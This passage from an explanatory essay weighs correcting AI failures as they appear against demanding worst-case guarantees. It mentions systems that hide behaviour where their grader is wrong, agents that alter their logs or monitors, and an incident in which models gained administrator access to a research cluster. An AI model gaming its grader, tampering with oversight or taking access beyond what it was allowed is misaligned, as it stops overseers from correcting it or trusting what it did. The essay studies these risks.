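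Researchers also have limited attention, and those who spend it on exotic failures may never fix obvious defects. A critic in the discussion on Arbital argued that many proposals for controlling AI have such defects, such as making AI systems 100 times as expensive to run. The critic preferred to find workable approaches first and apply the security mindset to them later, and guessed that this would have been the right order in the early days of cryptography. The argument is persuasive as long as the early versions can't do irreparable harm.

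### When each policy is better

Correcting failures as they appear is better when a single failure does limited harm, people can undo most of that harm, and they notice the failure soon enough to stop it from being repeated many times. Each repair also has to fix more than the one example people saw. Most uses of a reward model to improve an assistant's writing probably meet these conditions, so demanding worst-case guarantees there would sacrifice a lot of usefulness for little protection.

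A worst-case standard is better when a failure would be irreversible, or when a system can predict where its grader is wrong and hide what it does there. Both conditions become more likely as developers give capable agents access to important systems. A developer that can't meet the standard can withhold that access or keep the grader's score out of training. In other cases, the choice depends on how fast people can detect failures compared with how fast a system can do damage.

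A developer who chooses correction still needs a few parts of the system to withstand a search. Someone has to be able to stop the system, restore what it has damaged and find out what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can work out why it failed. An agent that can alter those logs, or its own monitor, can prevent the corrections the policy relies on. During the July incident, the models gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. LeCun's policy depends on people always being able to change a system's objective, so developers would need strong evidence of that before they start the system.
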